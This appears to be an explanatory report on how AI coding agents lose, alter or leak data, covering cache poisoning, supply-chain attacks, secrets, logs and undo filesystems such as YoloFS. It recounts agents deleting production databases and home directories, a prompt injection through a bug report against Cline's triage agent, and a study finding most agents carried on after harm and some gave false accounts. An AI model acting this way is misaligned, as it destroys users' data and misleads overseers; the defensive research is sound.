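Much cloud infrastructure is regenerable by design. A developer writes down which servers a service needs, and the provider can create new ones from that description in minutes. Deleting a faulty server and replacing it is often a sensible repair. But the description doesn't contain the data, so a new database server starts empty.

Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that an agent applied this kind of repair to a database. The customer had asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the PostgreSQL server and its disk, then set up a new server with an empty disk. The old disk had held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. This is one person's report, and Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent submits all destructive operations for review first,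 so the customer may have approved the change without realising what it included.

A repair like this can pass an automatic test for the original fault, because the new server starts, accepts connections and returns no errors. The server is replaceable, which makes deleting it look safe. A regenerability rule would correctly allow the agent to delete the server, and would prevent the loss only if it treated the disk as a separate item.

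Rebuilding also takes time, during which people can't use the service. Crane spent all of Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. They could regenerate some of the data because some of the inputs had survived in other companies' systems, but the process was slow and incomplete. Some newer customers still had active billing accounts but were missing from the restored database. After the full recovery, any bookings made over the weekend presumably had to be added to the recovered data.

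The expected-loss rule can include the time lost during a restoration. Suppose the restoration is certain to work, but 50 rental companies each lose four hours of work, or 12,000 minutes in total. If one deletion in fifty is a mistake, the expected loss per deletion is 240 minutes. The harness should therefore ask before deleting a production database, even if it has a perfect backup.

### Four rules applied to both deletions

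The table shows how four possible rules would have treated the mirror and the PocketOS volume. Bold marks the decisions that would have allowed the loss.

| Allow the deletion if ... | Mirror folder | PocketOS volume |
|---|---|---|
| a name or label indicates a test copy | **Allows** | **Allows** |
| a script can rebuild the named target | **Allows** | **Allows**, if the rule assumes a staging database |
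| a recent copy exists | **Allows** | **Allows** |
| everything that would disappear is regenerable or has a recent copy that the action can't delete | Blocks | Blocks |

The last rule is much harder to apply, because the harness must first find out what would be deleted. For a cloud volume, a few requests to the provider might be enough. For a script an agent has just written, the harness may have to run it on a disposable copy of the disk and list the missing files, much as Caper does inside a container. That copy must include the links and whatever they point to, or the trial will miss the files at risk.

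None of the four rules depends on whether anyone wanted the deletion. The developer with the mirror had asked for an update that involved replacing the old copy, but nobody at PocketOS had asked the agent to delete any volume, even one of sample data.

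## Cached builds and secrets: why permission to delete is not permission to write or read

Whether data can be regenerated determines how much harm deleting it does. But an agent can also do harm without deleting anything, by changing a file that other programs later run, or by reading a file and passing its contents to an outsider. A rule that lets agents act freely on regenerable data permits both.

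The table gives the main harm from each operation when an agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

| Data | Delete | Modify | Read and pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build cache | The next build is slower | Later builds run the altered files, perhaps with more authority than the agent had | Outsiders get the compiled programs and any password saved with them |
| Installed dependencies | Someone must reinstall them, which may bring in new code | The application runs altered code, and Git doesn't report the change | Little harm, unless the packages are private |
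| Source | Permanent loss if there is no copy | Altered code may reach users if nobody reviews it | Outsiders get private code; no harm if it is already public |
| Secrets | An interruption for an access key; for an encryption key, the loss of everything it protects | Programs can't log in, or connect to the wrong account | Outsiders can use the secret until someone revokes it, and sometimes afterwards |

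Only the "Delete" column matches the division between regenerable and irreplaceable data. The build cache, for example, is the safest of the four to delete but one of the most dangerous to change.

### Why builds trust a cache

A build cache stores the results of earlier work so that later builds can skip it. On GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and releases automatically, a job typically uses a cache like this:

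1. The job computes a key, often from the name of the operating system and a fingerprint of the lockfile.
2. It requests the cache entry with that key.
3. If the entry exists, the job unpacks its files into the project folder. If not, the job does the work itself and saves the result under the key.
4. Later steps run the files.

The key identifies the inputs that the files should have come from, but nothing in this process checks the files themselves, so anyone who can save an entry can save different files under the same key. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that cache contents are "not signed or verified" and that a job may execute them.

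A trial rebuild could check cached build outputs, but it would take the time the cache was meant to save. The build tool Bazel records a fingerprint of each output file, which can expose a damaged file. But whoever uploads the outputs also supplies the record that links them to a build step.

A cache can also return the wrong output when nobody has attacked it. According to Bazel's documentation, two developers with different compilers can share outputs by mistake, because Bazel doesn't track tools outside the project folder.

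The same documentation suggests that a team might let only its automatic build system write to a shared cache, while developers read from it. If someone tampers with the cache, the remedy is to delete it. Bazel can't match stored outputs to the builds they came from, so the team has to delete either everything or whatever is old. The team loses only time, because it can regenerate what it deletes.

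Letting an agent delete cache entries can be unsafe even if the agent can't change them. On GitHub, nobody can change an existing entry, but deleting one frees its key for a replacement. Deletion is harmless only if the harness also restricts who can save new entries.

### The Cline release

Cline is a coding agent with more than five million users. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a second agent, running Claude, to sort bug reports in Cline's public repository. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could write a report that made the agent run a program. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the sorting job had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, which should have limited the damage. But it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did have them.

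The cache held a copy of `node_modules`. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could replace the cached packages with altered ones, which the release job would unpack and run that night.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the maintainers then fixed it within 30 minutes. They removed the sorting agent and stopped the release jobs from using the cache. They also tried to replace the publishing credentials but revoked the wrong token, and on 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

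The intruder left the program unchanged from the previous release but added an installation step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated agent that is not malicious. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. The incident affected people who installed that version during a period of about eight hours, but not users of Cline's extensions for code editors. With the same token, the intruder could have published something much worse.

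The advisory doesn't explain how the intruder got the token. Snyk attributes the theft to the flaw Khan had found. It also notes suspicious cache failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, but it is unclear who caused them.

Cline lost no data. The cache met all four conditions for regenerable data, and deleting it would only have slowed one build, so a rule based on regenerability would have let the sorting agent write to it.

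Cline now publishes with short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token. GitHub also changed its service, as described in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026). Previously, every job could write to the cache, including jobs that strangers could start. Now, if someone who isn't a collaborator can trigger a job that uses the main branch's cache, the job can only read from that cache. Under this rule, a job started by a stranger's bug report could have read Cline's cache but not changed it.

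Some builds are slower as a result. When a restricted job tries to save to the cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues without saving. A project that wants caching for such jobs must add a separate, trusted job to fill the cache. The change does not restrict reading, so anyone who can open a pull request can still read the cache of the branch it targets. GitHub therefore advises against keeping passwords there.

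### Dependencies that arrive again on demand

Reinstalling a package writes new files to the computer, and their author may be a stranger. LiteLLM is a Python package for calling language models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, with code for stealing credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud access keys, database passwords and the keys people use to log in to servers, then sent them to an outside address. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed reports that version 1.82.8 ran this code every time Python started, even if a project didn't use the package.

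PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the public registry for Python packages, puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, although its advice covers anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours. The altered versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, people and automatic jobs would have installed LiteLLM roughly 258,000 times in PyPI's window, so nearly half of those installs took the newest version instead of one specified in advance.

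Suppose an agent had deleted and reinstalled a project's Python packages on the morning of the LiteLLM attack. The folder would have been regenerable, because the project listed LiteLLM, the registry was working, the installation took a minute and the agent had permission. But the agent would have replaced a clean copy of LiteLLM with one that stole the developer's keys. Willison cited the attack that day as an example of what auto mode's rule for listed packages would let through.

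A lockfile would have prevented this by specifying an earlier version. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image was safe because it used fixed versions. PyPI adds that a lockfile should contain a fingerprint of each download, which the output of the command `pip freeze` lacks. A version number alone gives weaker protection because a project can add files to a version it has already released. In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Its staff knew of no attack that had added files this way.

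PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published within a recent period, such as the last three days. The LiteLLM attack and a similar one on the Telnyx package both ended within four hours, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided both. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. If most people waited, fewer early users would notice an attack, leaving more of the detection to researchers who scan new packages.

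An agent can also alter files already on the computer. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in a sandbox can still change the project's build scripts, editor tasks and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at moments such as a commit). The developer may later run any of these outside the sandbox without meaning to. Changes to Git hooks don't appear in `git diff`, so a developer who reviews only that output will miss them. Docker recommends treating an agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

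### Lost keys and leaked keys

If an agent deletes the example project's `.env` file, somebody with the right account can normally replace the access keys in it. A new key does the same job as the old one, much as a reinstalled package does, so losing a key is usually an inconvenience.

Revoking a leaked key prevents further use, but it can't make the key secret again or take back data a thief has already copied. Reversibility Classes therefore puts deliberate disclosure in R4. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the confirmed harms and working attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection, and an inventory of lost files would have missed all of them.

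Many owners never revoke a leaked key. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Cline's maintainers acted but left the important token active. Short-lived credentials reduce the danger because they expire even if nobody notices the leak.

Copying a secret makes it harder to lose but easier to leak. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each, in data from 6,943 machines that an earlier attack had compromised. If a harness backs up `.env` before an agent edits it, the file becomes recoverable, but there is one more copy to protect.

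GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The difference may come partly from the kinds of projects involved, and a person still decides what to publish. But an agent that never sees a key can't copy it into the code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code holds only a limited credential in cloud sessions, and a separate program exchanges it for the real GitHub token. The agent can still misuse its GitHub access during the session, so permission to use a secret needs its own limits.

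### Encryption keys

An encryption key a few dozen bytes long can protect terabytes of data. Amazon Web Services warns that deleting a key from its Key Management Service generally makes the data encrypted with it unrecoverable, even though the encrypted files remain on disk.

Deleting an encryption key can make backups useless even when the backups themselves are intact. Suppose a company encrypts its production database and three backups with the same key, and keeps the backups with different providers. The company can recover if the database is deleted, but not if the key is, because all four copies become unreadable. Under the expected-loss rule, V for the key is therefore the value of everything it protects.

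Even with a copy of a deleted key, a customer may not be able to recover the data it encrypted. AWS lets customers import some keys created elsewhere. If they delete only the imported key material, they can import it again. But if they delete the whole record of a symmetric key (the kind that both encrypts and decrypts), importing the same material into a new record won't let them decrypt the old data, because AWS ties each piece of encrypted data to the original record.

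AWS doesn't store a count of what each key has encrypted, so a customer has to work out a key's past use from logs. AWS makes the customer wait 7 to 30 days before a deletion takes effect. The key doesn't work during that time, so a program that needs it may fail while the customer can still cancel. But if the key is needed only for an archive that nobody opens for a year, nothing will fail during the wait. AWS recommends disabling a key instead of deleting it when there is any doubt.

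According to CryoVault Solutions (2026), AWS now also lets customers block the deletion of recently used keys. This is a sensible automatic check, since recent use is good evidence that someone needs the key. However, a key that has gone unused for a long time may still be needed to decrypt archives.

Secrets can't be classed as a group as either regenerable or irreplaceable data. An access key is usually replaceable, while an encryption key may be the least replaceable item a company has, and disclosing either one can't be undone. The owner of a leaked access key should destroy it immediately, but the owner of a leaked encryption key must re-encrypt the data with a new key before destroying the old one.

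### Logs look like clutter

Nobody can regenerate a log, because running the program again records the new run and not the old one. Logs still have many of the usual signs of disposable data, since programs write them automatically, they grow quickly and people rarely open them. Losing the log of a routine test hardly matters, but losing the record of what an agent did matters a great deal.

Claude Code saves a full transcript of each session on the user's computer. Willison (2025) had 379 megabytes of them, which an agent asked to free disk space would be likely to delete. Anthropic's documentation places these transcripts in the same application folder as caches and saved copies of files, so a rule that allows deletions throughout that folder would let an agent delete evidence of past sessions along with the clutter.

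By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. Some users complained when theirs disappeared, and according to dev.ua, which cites The Register, Anthropic replied that the limit is a documented security measure. The limit makes sense because a transcript may contain passwords and private code that the agent read. Willison called the default "nasty" and set his limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Anthropic and Willison weigh the risk of disclosure against the risk of loss differently, and knowing whether data can be regenerated doesn't settle which risk matters more.

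After the LiteLLM attack, LiteLLM published scripts that search the logs of old build jobs for the two altered versions. A developer who had since reinstalled the package would see only a clean version on the computer, so the log might be the only evidence that someone had stolen the keys. An agent that deleted both the packages and the logs while cleaning up would have removed that evidence.

Changing a log can be worse than deleting it, because a deletion at least leaves a visible gap. The safest arrangement is to let the agent add entries but not alter or remove them, and to store the log where the agent's credentials don't give it access. For cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps audit logs of all operations. A transcript on the user's own laptop is much less protected, because the agent normally runs with that user's privileges.

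### Separate labels for loss, tampering and disclosure

A defender of regenerability could reply that these cases only require more labels. Each item would have separate labels for loss, tampering and disclosure, and the harness would check whichever fits the proposed action. `node_modules` would be safe to delete or read but risky to change. An audit log would be risky to delete, change or read.

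This is a good reply, and auto mode already works partly this way. Anthropic has added rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information, and the harness checks whether a Git push goes to a public, private or trusted destination. In one internal incident, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. The classifier blocked the attempt, although publishing the report would not have destroyed any data.

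A single scale of severity can't replace the three labels, because the harness has to take into account which operation it is grading. Anthropic's scale of harm rates leaking a company's entire source code 10 and deleting rows from a production database 7. That ranking is reasonable, but deleting the same source code may do almost no harm if every developer has a copy.

The first drawback is that the seven items in the example project would need 21 labels instead of seven. The three kinds of label also depend on different facts, which can change while the data stays the same. A new backup changes the label for loss, and making a repository public changes the one for disclosure. The tampering label for Cline's cache depended on which other jobs used it and what credentials they had, so whoever labelled the cache would have needed to know how the release process worked.

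The labels can also conflict. Backing up `.env` reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of disclosure, and deleting old transcripts does the reverse. If the harness always applies the strictest label, it may block the backup, and a bad edit could then destroy the only copy.

Few users are likely to maintain all this. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The companies that make harnesses and run the services would therefore have to supply most of the labels. GitHub's change to its cache worked this way. It protected projects whose developers had never thought about who could write to the cache, and only projects that relied on the old behaviour needed any work.

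## YoloFS: keeping every file change undoable

A harness would need fewer labels if people could undo whatever an agent did to their files. It could let the agent delete `node_modules` or a folder of notes without first working out which one somebody could rebuild. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files), for this purpose. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The name refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent without permission prompts.

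YoloFS was presented in 2026 at SOSP, an operating systems conference, together with a study of 290 reports. The first section's figures on file losses come from that study.

### The 290 reports

Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as working attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand, had an agent use the resulting definitions to label all 290, and reviewed the agent's work.

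Overwriting was more common than deletion among the 207 incidents and attacks, so a rule that covers only deletion would miss the largest group. In 42% of cases, the harm reached files outside the project. Most users noticed at once, but where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. An April preprint by Zhong and colleagues puts the number of cases with a known outcome at 180. Nobody could fully reverse the harm in 40% of these, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%.

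Some of the losses would have been hard to prevent with labels. One agent copied documents and then deleted the originals, but it had copied only the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud leaves on a computer when it stores the contents online. The user lost 110 legal documents. A rule requiring a copy before deletion would have allowed this unless it also required checking the copy's contents. Another agent changed a script that generated voice samples, and the changed script deleted 50 of them. The script could presumably generate more, but the user had spent seven sessions choosing those 50.

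These figures can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, which may reflect their popularity and public bug trackers more than their safety. Unnoticed harm is rarely reported. The 8% of cases in which the affected user never found out are in the sample only because security researchers described them. YoloFS's *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse* notes that each percentage excludes cases with unknown values, so the percentages for recovery and for agents' reactions cover different sets of reports.

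### What six harnesses protect

Zhong and colleagues also compared the protections in six harnesses. The table gives the defaults from early 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default. The last column comes from the preprint.

| Harness | Files outside the project | Built-in rules for shell commands | Sandbox | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | About 150 | Optional | File tools only |
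| Codex | Asks before reading, refuses writes | 120 | On, with a way out | None |
| OpenCode | Asks | 10 | None | Hidden Git repository |
| Gemini CLI | Refuses | 75 | Optional | Hidden Git repository |
| Cursor | Allows | None | On, with a way out | File tools only |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuses | 122 | Optional | File tools only |

The second column applies only to the harness's own file tools. If a harness blocks an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, the agent can often still read it with the shell command `cat`. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

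Most harnesses try to close it with rules that match the text of shell commands, but the text doesn't reliably show what a command will do. Blocking `rm` still leaves an agent able to delete files with `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands. The same command can also have very different effects in different projects, as `make clean` does. Filters that failed to account for commands' effects contributed to 52 reports.

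Approving a type of command in advance is awkward for the same reason. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a multi-line script using `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The permission prompt included an option to allow `sed -i` without asking again, which would have let the agent edit any file this way.

The harnesses' undo features have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* warns that Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes made with its file tools but not those made by shell commands. Shell commands account for 65% of the damage in the preprint, so this kind of undo feature would miss most of it.

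### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS runs on top of the computer's ordinary filesystem. A hook in the harness starts each of the agent's commands inside YoloFS, which then handles every file operation, whichever program performs it. Three structures keep the agent's changes away from the real files:

- A file store holds the contents of files that the agent has created or changed. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store, and the command changes the copy.
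- A map in memory lists the paths that differ from the real disk. Each entry leads to a file in the store, to a real file that now has another name, or to nothing.
- A journal records each change to the map in order, including what the path led to before.

Deleting a file adds an entry that points to nothing and leaves the real file in place. Renaming a 20-gigabyte checkpoint takes no extra space, because the new name points to the existing file.

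By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command writes to a file already in the store, YoloFS creates a new version and keeps the old one. The agent can return to any marker, an operation Zhong and colleagues call travel. YoloFS replays the journal entries that led to that marker to rebuild the map. It keeps the abandoned entries, so the agent can reverse a mistaken undo and the user can check what the agent tried.

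Only the user can commit the changes to the real disk or abort the session, which discards them. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, the system handles Git commands like any other file operation. A user can therefore recover from `git clean -fdx`, which deletes ignored files that Git never stored, and from the deletion of `.git`.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS controls read access in advance. Users can set each file or folder to allow, deny, ask, read-only, or ask before writing, and the most specific rule applies. Under "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user its name, the path, and whether it is trying to read or write. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the request. The user can save an answer as a lasting rule, but the agent can't change the rules or answer its own requests.

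### One build command

Zhong and colleagues use the example of an agent that runs `cargo build` on a Rust project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which logs the user in to other computers. Suppose the script also damages two files in the project:

| Step in the build | Real disk | Result inside YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Creates `target/app` | Has no such file | The path leads to stored file 1 |
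| Rewrites `src/main.rs` | Keeps the original | The path leads to stored file 2 |
| Deletes `notes.md` | Keeps the original | The path leads to nothing |
| Tries to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | Keeps the key | The build pauses until the user answers |

The user can decide much more easily than if the prompt showed only `cargo build`, because compiling a program rarely requires a login key. If the user refuses, the key stays private.

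When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a summary of the changed files and the refused read. The agent recognises the attack, travels back to the snapshot from before the build, and tries another dependency. Travelling back restores `src/main.rs` and `notes.md` and removes the compiled program. The harness did not need to classify `target/app` as regenerable or `notes.md` as irreplaceable.

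### Tests with hidden damage

To test whether agents would correct such damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroys files. In three tasks, the damage was visible in a single readable script. In the others, it was hidden behind several scripts or in a compiled program with no source code. Each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The agent with YoloFS was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and it was not told to look for damage.

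| Setup | Agent undid the damage | Damage held for the user's review | Agent or harness asked first | Real files destroyed | Command never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex's result is weaker than it looks because its prompts showed the command but not its hidden damage, so a user could easily have approved it.

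In one of the eight corrected tasks, a supposed code formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent went back to the earlier snapshot, read the script and concluded that it was destructive. In another, a compiled program meant to check the code for errors deleted two files, which the agent found "unusual for a linting tool". The agent could not have read that program's source in advance, so the list of effects was the only practical evidence.

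The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks because it seemed to fit the request:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original folder. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with default settings. The agent judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
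- A program for repairing configuration files reset them, and the agent took the changes for fixes.

Knowing which data was irreplaceable would have helped in at least the second task, because a plausible new `.env` doesn't restore the passwords in the old one. If YoloFS had marked the file as having no other copy, the agent would have had a reason to stop even though the change looked routine. A label can therefore be useful after a command runs as well as before.

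Eight successes in 11 tasks are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Every task also contained real damage, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would undo a legitimate change. Wu, Chen and colleagues measured this for their system, Caper, by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless version. The small size of the projects probably helped the agent, since a deleted document is easier to spot in a list of five changes than in a list of 5,000.

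### Prompts and speed

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. The paths were inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link.

| | YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Prompts per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Prompts per task inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
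| Prompts per task outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

YoloFS produced fewer than half as many permission prompts as Claude Code, and agents using it completed about the same share of tasks. Codex matched YoloFS on both measures, but it lets an agent change project files without keeping the old versions. YoloFS's advantage over Claude Code is probably smaller now, because Claude Code's auto mode removes many of the same prompts.

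The count also leaves out the final review, since it includes only the points where an agent can't continue without the user. At 15 seconds per prompt, avoiding half a prompt per task saves 7.5 seconds. A two-minute review at the end of a session would cancel the time saved on 16 tasks. The review is still worthwhile if it catches more mistakes than the prompts did, which the study did not test.

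YoloFS is fast. It read and wrote a large file at speeds within 2% of the ordinary Linux filesystem's. In a longer test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, it added 3.5 seconds, the time it took to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, the standard Linux tool for layering changes over existing files, took 18% longer than YoloFS. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS kept working at full speed with hundreds.

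### Changes that staging can't undo

Staging file changes, as YoloFS does, could have prevented some of the worst recent losses. In July 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in a Mac home directory during a clean-up. A second agent reviewing the work had reportedly expanded `$HOME` to the wrong path. Staging would have kept every one of those files, but YoloFS itself runs only on Linux.

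A filesystem can hold back only the file changes that pass through it. PocketOS's agent deleted the production volume by sending a web request, so a review in YoloFS would not have listed the deleted database. The AI Incident Database also lists a report that a Claude Opus 5 agent reset a live production database hosted by Supabase, another cloud provider. Zhong and colleagues treat protection for such services as separate work. Such protection is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

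YoloFS may not protect even a database on the developer's own laptop. If the developer started the database server before the session, the server runs outside YoloFS. The agent's command sends it a request, and the server writes to the real disk. YoloFS would then add no protection for the example project's hand-entered test cases. They would be safe if the agent started the server itself, or if the database were a plain file that the agent's program opened directly.

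Secrets inside the project are another gap. In the tests, agents could read anything in the project folder, which normally includes `.env`, without a prompt. A user can deny access to `.env`, but the rule applies to every program the agent runs, so the application couldn't read its own passwords when the agent tested it. Somebody still has to decide which files are secret and what the agent may do with them.

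### One lost document among thousands of changes

YoloFS preserves the original files until the user commits. After that, the user can recover them only from another copy, so the final review is the last chance to notice a loss while YoloFS can still undo it.

Reinstalling packages or compiling a large program can change thousands of files. At one second per file, reading a list of the 100,000 files in the kernel test would take almost 28 hours. If a rebuild changes 10,000 files and also deletes one document, a user who checks 100 random entries has about a 1% chance of seeing the deletion.

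Grouping the changes by folder helps somewhat. In a demonstration on their website, Zhong and colleagues show a packaging command that deletes the 47 files in `src` and creates 47 in `release`. The summary gives each folder one line, so a user would probably notice that the source code was gone. But if a command deletes one handwritten page from a folder of 3,000 generated ones, a summary of that folder hides the loss.

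The sensible solution is to list lost and overwritten irreplaceable files first and regenerable ones last. That requires the same distinction that undo was supposed to replace. If an irreplaceable document is mislabeled as regenerable, the harm now comes later, when its loss is listed at the bottom and the user commits without reading that far.

Judging the data is easier during the review, though. Before a deletion, a harness has to estimate the chance that a rebuild will work, which is the most uncertain number in the expected-loss rule. By the time of the review, the agent has often done the rebuild, so the harness can check whether the packages arrived and the tests passed.

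If the user edits the real `src/main.rs` while the agent's version awaits review, committing the agent's version could overwrite the user's edit. *Can You Undo It?* found that restoring saved copies can cause the same kind of loss.

### The cost of keeping everything

Zhong and colleagues measured YoloFS's speed but not how much disk space it uses. YoloFS copies a whole file the first time a command writes to it, and again at the first write after each new snapshot. If the test database is a single 400-megabyte file and 50 commands each change one row, YoloFS stores 50 versions, or 20 gigabytes.

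Deleting files during a YoloFS session also frees no disk space until the user commits the changes. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had to bring disk use below 90%, and in YoloFS, even deleting every cache on the computer would not help until the user committed. If an agent reinstalls `node_modules`, the disk holds both the old and new folders until the commit. Staging also would not have prevented an incident in one of the 290 reports, in which an agent filled a disk with an 851-gigabyte output file.

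A system could save space by keeping old versions of irreplaceable files only. Compiled output is the obvious thing to leave out because it is large, changes with every build and is usually easy to produce again. But if the system labels a folder of chosen voice samples as "generated", it won't keep their old versions either. It would be safer to keep every version for a day and then discard only the regenerable ones, since many people notice a loss within hours.

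### Parallax's snapshots before destructive actions

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves much less. It copies the affected data before any action it classes as destructive, such as overwriting or deleting a file or changing a configuration. The action then changes the real file immediately. If the user later finds a mistake, they can restore the copy with a rollback command. The system keeps 100 snapshots by default and discards them after 30 days.

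Unlike YoloFS, Parallax doesn't require the user to approve a long list of changes before they take effect. It also lets the user undo an action days later, whereas YoloFS's protection ends at the commit. But Parallax must recognise a destructive action in advance and know which data it will affect. That is simple when the agent asks a file tool to delete `notes.md`, but if the agent runs a formatter that secretly deletes `notes.md`, the request contains neither the deletion nor the file's name, so Parallax would probably save nothing useful. YoloFS catches this case because it works at the level of individual file operations.

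The limit of 100 snapshots could also lose data. If each overwrite creates a snapshot, an agent that damages a document and then edits 100 other files pushes out the only good copy, perhaps within an hour. A harness could reduce this risk by discarding snapshots of regenerable files first. Fokou acknowledges that rollback may not work for sent emails or calls to outside services, and recommends that a person approve such irreversible actions.

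Both designs still require someone to choose which version to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a technically complete snapshot may contain a document that had already failed a check, or a plan based on outdated assumptions. If the files are restored to an hour earlier but the conversation isn't, the agent may also rely on work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context along with its files, and keeps a separate record of failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
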